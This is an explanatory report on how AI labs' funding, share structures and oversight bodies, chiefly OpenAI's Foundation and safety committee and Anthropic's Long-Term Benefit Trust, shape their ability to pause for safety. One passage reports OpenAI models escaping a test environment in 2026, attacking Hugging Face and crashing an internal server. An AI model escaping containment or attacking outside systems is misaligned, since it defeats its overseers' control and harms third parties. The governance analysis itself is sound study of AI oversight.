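# Financing structures intended to let an AI lab afford restraint

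## What money an AI lab needs, and how its funders can press it to continue

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Two such labs, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do not belong to a larger technology company. Building the models costs more than the labs have so far earned from them, so they depend on investors, lenders and cloud-computing firms. Most of these funders make a good return only if the lab keeps selling better models. Yet Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Several labs have therefore adopted legal and financial arrangements intended to let them slow down for safety without their funders overruling or ruining them.

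Restraint means a lab's choice to delay, limit or stop training or releasing a model for safety reasons, even though this leaves the lab worse off. A lab that shelves a model because nobody would buy it is therefore not showing restraint. A pause is the strongest form of restraint, in which the lab stops training or using new models for a time.

### Where the money comes from

An AI lab's largest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train models and run them for customers. Compute and infrastructure took $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). OpenAI is spending faster, and expects its cash outflow to exceed its inflow by $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn,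 says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*, relaying a report by The Information). The compute target it gave investors in February was $600 billion, and a July presentation raised it to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The OpenAI figures are leaks that the company has not published, whereas Anthropic's come from its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public.

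Labs raise the biggest sums by selling shares. At first they sell privately, in rounds, each at a price negotiated with the new investors. In November 2026, Anthropic listed on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion in a record initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public), according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A lab never has to repay this money, but the buyers' return depends on what the shares are worth later, so they have the most to lose of any funders from a long delay.

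A convertible note is a loan that the lender may swap for shares, so its holder remains a creditor if the lab does badly but can share in the gain if it does well. Such notes can make a lab look much closer to failure than it is. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explained that $72.4 billion of that came from the rising value of notes and similar instruments. The company's valuation had gone up, which made the notes worth more to their holders, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss for the company even though no cash is paid out. The operating loss for those six months, a better guide to how long the company could keep operating, was $693 million.

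Labs also rely on ordinary debt, often indirectly. Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line from banks, but in its larger deals a separate company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to the lab, while the chipmaker Broadcom backstops the lenders. Hindustan Times reported that the first of these deals raised $35 billion. The lab owes rent instead of interest, and the rent is due even in months when it makes little use of the chips.

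Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, rent computing power to it, resell Claude to their own customers and offer competing models. Microsoft also rents computing power to Anthropic, resells Claude and offers competing models. The three firms' cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Critics call the cloud companies' investments circular, because the cash they invest comes back to them as rent. Investors also pay some of the promised money in tranches, instalments that are due only when the lab meets a condition.

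Customers supply the rest, and revenue is the only source that gives nobody a claim on the company. A lab that could live on revenue alone would have little to fear if a funder refused it money. Anthropic is close to this point. It made an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter, according to figures Dina collected. The same pause would therefore put quite different financial strain on the two companies.

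### Votes, profits and directors' duties

An ordinary share carries both control rights, which are the power to vote on company matters and to elect or remove directors, and economic rights, which are the claim to dividends and to the proceeds of a sale. A company can separate them by issuing several classes of share, and Anthropic does so to an unusual degree. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one class elects most of the directors and a single founders' share casts 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and neither has any economic rights. Another class, held mainly by business partners, has full economic rights and almost no vote.

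Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act carefully and loyally in the interest of the company and its shareholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. He argued that even directors who thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum would have breached their duty by refusing an offer so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. But the duty is strictest in a sale. American courts generally defer to directors on ordinary business decisions, so a shareholder who sued over a delayed model would probably have a weaker case than the Twitter example suggests.

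OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors a defence when they turn down profit but does not oblige them to do so, and the experts ABC News quoted thought it leaves a company wide leeway in judging its own benefit to society. PBC status by itself also does not change shareholders' voting power, so those who hold a majority of the control rights can still elect directors who strike the balance differently.

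### Three channels of pressure

Funders can press a lab most directly through their legal rights. Shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive, so a majority that objects to a pause can end it with one shareholder vote and one board meeting. Investors may also hold contractual vetoes, and lenders can usually demand early repayment after a default. A company can remove most of this pressure by giving the votes to people who have no money at stake, but funders may demand better terms in return. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested before the listing that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the stock. The shares sold at $83, above the company's proposed range of $70 to $78, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Perhaps investors valued the protections, or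 perhaps they did not expect anyone to use them. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School leaned towards the view that Anthropic wanted shareholders' money for a contest to build AI that acts more independently, even though it admitted that its safety work might not keep up. Investors who bought on those terms could fairly regard a long pause as a change of plan.

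Funders without voting rights can still press a lab by declining to pay for its next round. OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when too few investors came forward, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026). Investors were reportedly worried about the valuation, and a pause would have given them another reason to worry.

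Labs reserve computing capacity years ahead, often through take-or-pay contracts, which they must pay even if a pause leaves the capacity unused. Anthropic has signed very large ones with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Many of the labs' own customers, however, pay only for what they use. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned of this mismatch in its prospectus, saying that slower growth than it expects could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had said in a podcast that a growth forecast wrong by a single year could bankrupt the company. He was talking about misjudged demand, but a deliberate pause could also leave revenue short of these commitments.

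Runway is how long a company can pay its bills from the cash it holds:

runway = cash ÷ (fixed outlays per year − revenue per year)

Fixed outlays are costs the lab cannot cancel during the pause, such as take-or-pay contracts, rent, interest and the wages of people it plans to keep. If revenue covers them, the cash never runs out and the formula sets no limit on how long the pause can last.

A hypothetical lab with $30 billion in cash, fixed outlays of $20 billion a year and revenue of $12 billion has a shortfall of $8 billion a year, so its runway is three and three-quarter years. But suppose customers leave as its models age, and revenue is $12 billion in the first year of the pause, $6 billion in the second and $3 billion in the third. The shortfalls are then $8 billion, $14 billion and $17 billion, and the money runs out in just under two and a half years. The fall in revenue shortens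 the runway by more than a year, even though the lab's spending hasn't increased.

The same effect appears in OpenAI's forecasts. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026), the company held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026. At the $40 billion burn forecast for 2027, that would last about two and a half years. But the forecast assumes that revenue triples from $35 billion to about $105 billion, so it implies roughly $145 billion of spending. If revenue stayed at $35 billion and OpenAI cut nothing, the shortfall would be $110 billion and the cash would last about eleven months. This is a crude worst case, because a company that paused would cancel what it could, and some of OpenAI's spending commitments are not binding. How much it could cancel matters more to its runway than how much cash it holds.

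Even if every funder agreed to the pause and offered more money to see it through, the lab could still lose its customers, its staff and its place among rivals. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months. On those numbers, a lab that released nothing for half a year would be selling products that some rivals give away. Its customers could also leave quickly. The Korea Times noted that many of Anthropic's largest customers are not locked into long-term contracts. Labs pay staff partly in shares, so a fall in the share price cuts their pay just as competitors come to hire them.

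Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1 filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". After a close reading, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will let outside evaluators in unilaterally but will slow the frontier only if the whole industry does. Amodei was firmer at the listing. In a message reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that the money from the sale only strengthened its resolve. Such a promise is easy to make before anyone has to act on it. The money lets Anthropic operate for longer, but it does much less to keep customers who can get a better model elsewhere.

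### When a pause is affordable

These pressures fit into one rough test. A pause is affordable when

funders' penalty + lost position < value of the safety gained

The funders' penalty covers whatever they can impose, such as dismissing the managers, withholding a tranche, charging more for capital or refusing to provide it. Lost position covers customers, staff and standing among rivals. The value on the right is the most that the people in control of the lab would give up for the safety they expect to gain. Outsiders cannot measure it well, and it varies with who holds the votes. Trustees with no shares may accept a loss that a pension fund would not, so moving control rights can change both sides of the test.

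The size of the penalty depends on the lab's runway. While the cash lasts, unhappy funders can make the next round smaller or more expensive. If the pause outlasts the cash, they can dictate terms or let the company fail, and the penalty jumps to close to the value of the whole firm.

Suppose the people running a lab would give up to $30 billion for the safety that a six-month pause would bring. They expect a pause to cost them $10 billion in penalties from their funders and $25 billion from falling behind rivals. The total is $35 billion, so they continue. If a better financing structure cuts the funders' penalty to $2 billion, the total falls to $27 billion and they pause. But if rivals are moving so fast that falling behind would cost $40 billion, they continue even if their funders impose no penalty.

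Financing structures can change the first term, which depends on investors, far more easily than the second, which depends on customers and rivals. A lab can write limits on investors' power into their contracts before it takes their money, but it has no such contracts with customers and rivals. Money helps a little, since a rich lab can match a competitor's salary offers or cut its own prices, but it cannot stop the competitor from releasing a better model. Rivals who carry on may also shrink the right-hand side, because one lab's pause adds less safety if another lab builds the same dangerous system a few months later.

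At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls the company that takes investors' money, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt releases. Anthropic has a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries and elects most of the company's directors. A pause reserve is money that a lab commits in advance for use during a pause, which directly extends how long it can operate before its money runs out. Safe Superintelligence has raised money from investors without a product to sell, so it has no customers to lose. Some owners, such as the parent companies of DeepMind and DeepSeek and the foundations that own some industrial firms, may be able to wait longer for a return than a venture fund can. Investors can also sign away some of their rights, for example through a covenant not to sue, which is a promise not to bring certain claims against the company or its directors.

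## OpenAI: a nonprofit in control of a company that needs investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity that nobody owned. Its certificate of incorporation, included in papers it filed with California's charity registry (OpenAI, 2017), set it up as a Delaware non-stock corporation, which has no shares. With no shareholders to elect directors, the board chose its own successors. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign by former OpenAI staff, lawyers and advocacy groups, contrasts this purpose with "the private gain of any person", a phrase from OpenAI's founding articles.

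Members of the public generally cannot sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose. In Delaware, the attorney general acts for the charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises OpenAI because it holds charitable assets there. These two officials later decided how much control the nonprofit kept.

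### The capped-profit company

A charity can accept gifts but cannot sell shares, and by 2019 OpenAI wanted more money than donors were giving it. It created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, and investors and employees could hold stakes in the subsidiary up to a maximum return. OpenAI set the maximum for its first investors at 100 times their money and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Any value above the cap belonged to the nonprofit:

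investor's payout = the smaller of (value of the stake) and (cap × money invested)

Suppose an early investor put in $10 million, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, or $1 billion. If the stake grew to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it, as in an ordinary company. If it grew to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

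The cap therefore did little to relieve everyday pressure, because investors below it gained from every extra dollar of profit and had the usual reasons to oppose a delay. It mattered if one lab built AGI first and earned enormous profits, because investors who had already reached their caps would gain nothing more from racing ahead. A lower cap takes effect much sooner. If an investor bought in when the company was worth $30 billion, with a hypothetical cap of ten times the investment, the cap would take effect at a value of about $300 billion, ignoring later share issues. OpenAI passed that value in 2025. Not For Private Gain noted that year that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its current caps, so outsiders cannot work out how much the nonprofit stood to receive.

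The nonprofit also had powers that did not depend on profit. Its board governed the subsidiary directly, under an operating agreement that put the mission first, and investors had no formal power to overrule the board. OpenAI had reserved AGI technology for the nonprofit to govern, and the licence held by Microsoft, its largest investor, did not cover that technology.

### November 2023: what gave way

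On 17 November 2023 four of the board's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

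Altman was back within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, although no court or shareholder vote had reversed his dismissal. The board had the legal power to dismiss him throughout, but it lacked the means to keep the company working after it used that power.

More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. A threat by staff to quit is usually weak, because leaving is hard and most of them would have to scatter to different employers. Microsoft made leaving easier. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and Microsoft indicated that others could follow. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its existing models, so the staff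 could have carried on much the same work there.

The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, and Altman's return was the obvious way to save it. Reuters reported on 20 November that some investors were considering suing the board, though the company's founding agreements gave them few grounds to do so.

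If the directors had refused to yield, they would have controlled a charity with a nearly empty company beneath it, while the people and much of the technology moved to Microsoft. The New York Times reported that Toner had told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That argument is sound if its destruction stops dangerous work. Here the work would probably have continued inside a larger firm with no nonprofit above it, so refusing would have lost nearly all of the company's value and gained very little safety.

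The episode is a better test of control than of restraint, because the directors were not trying to stop a particular model. Emmett Shear, who served briefly as interim chief executive, said they had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown in trust and found that the old board had acted within its discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors also told staff very little about their reasons. A board that published evidence of a dangerous model might keep more employees loyal, but the employees' shares would still fall in value.

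### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and spend its money on charitable work in health care, education and science. By then, several investors had made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring. Press reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated as between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

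OpenAI defended removing the caps in May 2025 by saying that the capped-profit structure suited a time "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", and that a world with many AGI companies called for ordinary stock. This argument has some force, because if several labs compete, no single one is likely to make the vast profits the cap was meant to redirect, and an investor who dislikes the cap can buy uncapped shares in a rival. But the argument also implies that competition for capital had weakened a safeguard.

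In an open letter, the campaign asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. It mainly argued that nonprofit control was part of the charity's purpose, so the directors had no legal authority to give it away. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, and her office hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Under pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

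This did not satisfy the campaigners. Not For Private Gain argued in a letter that month that the old operating agreement gave directors a primary duty to the mission, but that the new company's directors would have no such duty unless the company wrote one into its certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general eventually secured this duty, but only for decisions about safety and security.

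### The 2025 recapitalisation

The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. All shareholders now hold ordinary stock, with no cap on returns. The Foundation received 26% of the stock, worth about $130 billion at the time, plus a warrant for more shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation receives those shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the start, so the warrant would pay out at a valuation of roughly $5 trillion if no new shares were issued.

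Fortune (2025) reported that in the restructuring Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing but kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The restructuring preserved the nonprofit's safety powers, but this commitment could shorten the company's runway in a pause unless OpenAI can cancel or defer it.

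The Foundation controls the company through Class N common stock, a separate kind of share that carries the right to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's 26% economic stake could fall to 5% without affecting that right. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the promises California relied on when it agreed not to object, and Delaware secured nearly the same ones.

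| Term | What it provides | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation's board, by using its votes; the attorneys general, if that board neglects its duties |
| Safety and security decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general |
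| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release | The committee and the Foundation, under a contract with the company; the attorneys general |
| Separate directors | The SSC's chair and, within a year, one more director serve only on the Foundation's board | The attorneys general |
| Notice | The Foundation gives 21 days' warning before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | The attorneys general |

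Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove one, according to the company's certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain examined. Other investors can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements. If every share votes and the Foundation opposes the removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to agree. The Foundation's stake probably fell to around 22% after a funding round in March 2026, which would lower that figure to about 86%. Investors could in theory remove directors for favouring a pause, but only if nearly all of them agreed.

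The rule on safety decisions goes further than ordinary public benefit corporation law, which lets directors put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI's directors must leave profit out of these decisions entirely. This gives them a strong defence against an investor who sues over a delayed release, because the investor would have to argue that they should have considered something the company's own certificate forbids them to consider. Directors still balance interests in the usual way on other decisions, such as how much computing power to reserve, how much to borrow and when to raise money. Those choices determine how long the company's money lasts, so a board could run the company for growth until it could no longer afford a pause, and only then have to consider the mission alone.

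The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings and has access to the same information as its directors, but he cannot be a director of the company. The committee can stop a release even when the model falls below the danger levels in OpenAI's own policies. Its authority over training is less clear. The committee oversees safety processes in "model development and deployment" and can require "mitigation measures", but the strongest measure listed in the agreement is halting a release. Whether the committee could order a stop to training would depend on how a court, or OpenAI, interpreted the broader wording. Neither the contract that gives the committee its approval right nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines its authority is public.

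California's memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. It specifies no fines, so the attorney general would have to ask a judge for a remedy. The duty to give notice does not give the state a veto. If the Foundation's directors decided to surrender the Class N shares, which the memorandum leaves in their control, the state would have three weeks to study the plan and, if it objected, go to court under its general powers over charities. It could hire experts at the Foundation's expense, which would help a public office facing a company of this size. Enforcement depends on two elected officials and their successors being willing to act. Jennings said after the deal that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

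### Is the control real?

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, urged the attorneys general to reject an earlier version of the plan. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023 and that the nonprofit's controlling interest was only formal. On this view, the deal's new documents cannot fix the problem, because the old ones were stronger and failed.

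The overlap between the two boards supports this view. When the deal closed, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors only if its own directors vote to dismiss themselves or their colleagues. The shared directors attend annual training on keeping their two sets of duties separate. Courts accept that people can hold two offices, and directors of corporate groups routinely do, but they usually don't have to settle disputes between the public and investors worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

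Not For Private Gain judged the outcome more favourably. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called it "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no safety powers and the attorneys general with almost nothing to supervise. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, described the rule on safety decisions and the SSC's powers as "silver linings" in *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete.

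Not For Private Gain praised the deal only in comparison with the plan that OpenAI first put forward. It considered the deal a significant downgrade from the structure of 2019 to 2025, and regretted the loss of both the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. It also accepted much of the critics' case about the boards, writing that if directors who sit on both are loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and dismiss becomes "effectively meaningless". So the two camps disagree less about the facts than their headlines suggest. Public Citizen judges the deal more harshly because its standard is a charity that really governs its company.

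Even a Foundation with no independence from management would reduce investors' power. Not For Private Gain observed in a footnote that the appointment power could then serve chiefly to strengthen the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Such protection would help a chief executive who wanted to race as well as one who wanted to pause. The appointment power removes one source of pressure to continue but does not ensure that anyone wants to stop, which is why the SSC's independence matters so much.

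The Foundation's stake was worth about $190 billion at the March 2026 valuation, so a pause that cut the share price by a tenth would cost it $19 billion that it could otherwise give away. The warrant also rewards the Foundation for very fast growth, and Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC's judgement on releases. The rule against weighing shareholders' interests also covers the Foundation's, since it is a shareholder, but a director could obey that rule in good faith and still find it hard to forget how much money is at stake. Whether the stake could also pay for restraint, as an endowment might, is a separate question.

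### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it in its early years, sued the company and Altman over its move away from the nonprofit model. He alleged unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had put assets given for a public purpose to private use. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. The trial opened in federal court in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

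On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Fortune, 2026). The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted its finding and dismissed both claims. *The jury leaves us hanging* (Piedmont Exedra, 2026) explains that the claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the main one. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

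The verdict leaves the recapitalisation in place, but no court has ruled on whether the conversion was lawful. The attorneys general remain the main outside enforcers, since even a co-founder with ample funds could not get that ruling. The trial made some of the SSC's work public, because Kolter and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had to testify under oath.

### Have the terms been kept?

Kolter testified that the SSC had formally asked for a delay to a model twice. He said the committee had also asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which caused further delays. He reported no pushback from the company. This is the best public evidence that the committee's power works. It does not show how long or costly a delay the committee could impose, because the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or at what cost. A company may accept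 a short wait for more test results but resist a six-month halt.

Not For Private Gain (2026) published an audit of the agreements in September, nearly a year after the deal. Of the 20 commitments in its table, it rated five as compliant, eight as presumed compliant (mostly because nothing public suggested a breach), three as potentially noncompliant, one as partially compliant and one as uncertain. The other two had not yet fallen due. The formal structure was mostly intact. The Foundation still held its Class N shares, OpenAI had not changed the mission, and the SSC remained a committee of the Foundation.

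The three doubtful ratings concern how the arrangements work in practice. One is for the rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety issues. The group based this rating on the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers only about a week after the attack.

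This evidence proves less than the group's rating might imply. Poor monitoring can come from carelessness or haste, without any director weighing profits against safety, and nothing public shows that the question reached the board. That last point is more worrying for anyone relying on the SSC. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it told the committee about the earlier escapes, which began in May. The models did their damage during internal testing, before any release, when the committee's authority is least explicit. OpenAI has since put the committee in charge of overseeing its investigation, and it paused some training in August.

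A second doubt is whether the Foundation has the resources to supervise the company. The company must provide, free of charge, whatever staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement over what that includes. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public sign of any employee dedicated to overseeing the company. The SSC's members are part-time directors, the Foundation had no chief executive, and it made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the deal. Asked about safety research, Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". A supervisor need not conduct safety research itself, but his answer leaves out the Foundation's most important job, which is to supervise the company. The SSC would find it hard to overrule a company with thousands of employees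 if it had to rely on that company for all its facts and analysis.

The last of the three is the promise that most of the company's directors will be independent. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI meets a narrow definition of independence. By the group's count, however, six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, another customer. The company's board decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence, which makes this the easiest of the terms to satisfy on paper.

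By then, OpenAI had not appointed a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. In July it added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards. On 9 September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that there was a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. If he stays off the company's board, he appears to meet Delaware's term, which requires two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board, including Kolter. California's term instead requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which, read literally,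 could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. An attorney general would have little reason to insist on that reading, since a new member with Christiano's expertise and stated views serves the term's purpose better than moving an existing director off the company's board would.

The audit also found a gap in the rules the committee applies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, dates from April 2025, before the recapitalisation. OpenAI had said it would review the framework at least once a year. The framework was also meant to set out safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to revise the framework and to slow training in the meantime, but it had still not updated the framework when it declared on 1 September that its model Astra had reached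 the critical level in cybersecurity. The SSC can impose stricter measures than the framework requires, but it has to devise them without written standards and while customers are waiting for the model.

### The postponed stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026) linked the appointments of Vélez and Vince to a possible listing in 2027. On 12 September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling the moment ill-advised given the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). In late October, NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) still described OpenAI's plans as "temporarily on ice".

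Altman gave a fuller reason at the end of September. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public* (Raj, 2026) reports him saying that going public while the company was moving to much more capable models could press it to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. OpenAI's directors aren't allowed to consider those expectations in safety decisions, so his remark suggests that he doesn't expect the rule to block the pressure completely. Public shareholders can sell within seconds of a bad announcement, whatever the directors are allowed to consider. Altman also said that waiting too long to list would be "bad for the world", so he has only postponed this pressure.

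Delaying the listing also has a financial cost, because OpenAI has to raise money privately and investors had already balked at the size and price of its autumn round. Altman may have had other reasons to wait, such as investors' nervousness about AI shares, and safety is a more flattering explanation than weak demand. The available evidence is not enough to tell the two apart.

The Foundation could keep control of OpenAI after a listing. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to weaken the Class N rights or, with some exceptions for another class of stock, to create new shares that vote on directors. If OpenAI lists, its prospectus will have to describe the Class N rights. Not For Private Gain wants the company to commit before then to keeping those rights, in the first annual mission report the agreements require, and to confirm there that the SSC's contractual powers would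 also survive a listing.

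## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors but also owns more than a fifth of the company, so a delayed model costs it money. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has the right to choose most directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the directors' decisions. In 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic also gave its founders a fixed majority of the votes on most other matters. Whether anyone could make Anthropic pause, or stop it from pausing, depends on how the trust's and the founders' powers interact.

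### The 2023 design

Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh the interests of people other than shareholders, but those people have no way to make them do so. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that this gap matters more when a company can do more harm to people who have no dealings with it, and that AI's effects on such people could be unprecedented. It wanted most of its directors to answer to somebody besides investors.

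To do this, the company created Class T shares, which had almost no economic value but carried the right to elect and remove some of the directors, and gave them all to the trust. The trust began with one of the five seats and was to gain a second and then a third as time passed or as the company raised more money. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* gives the details from the company's charter, which a blogger at AI Lab Watch obtained from the state of Delaware in 2024. The trust was to gain the third seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board found that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition was met first, and the trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024.

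Because the LTBT is a purpose trust, it has no beneficiaries who could go to court if the trustees neglected their duties, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company gave this right to itself and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The AI Lab Watch blogger worried that investors could use this right to subvert the trust. He later reported that an independent person had told him such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules, though he had not verified this.

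The rules limit how far the trustees can go. Anthropic's trustees must ensure that the company balances shareholders' interests with its mission and the interests of people it affects, whereas OpenAI's directors must leave shareholders' interests out of safety decisions. Anthropic's trustees could defend a costly delay as a fair balance, but a pause that ruined the company would be harder to defend, and long-standing stockholders might have the right to challenge them over it.

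Anthropic picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about whom to appoint. They can ask the company for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information or because the request would cost far more than it is worth. Trustees also receive advance notice of some major decisions. The 2024 charter gave them five days to react before a transfer of shares carrying half or more of the votes.

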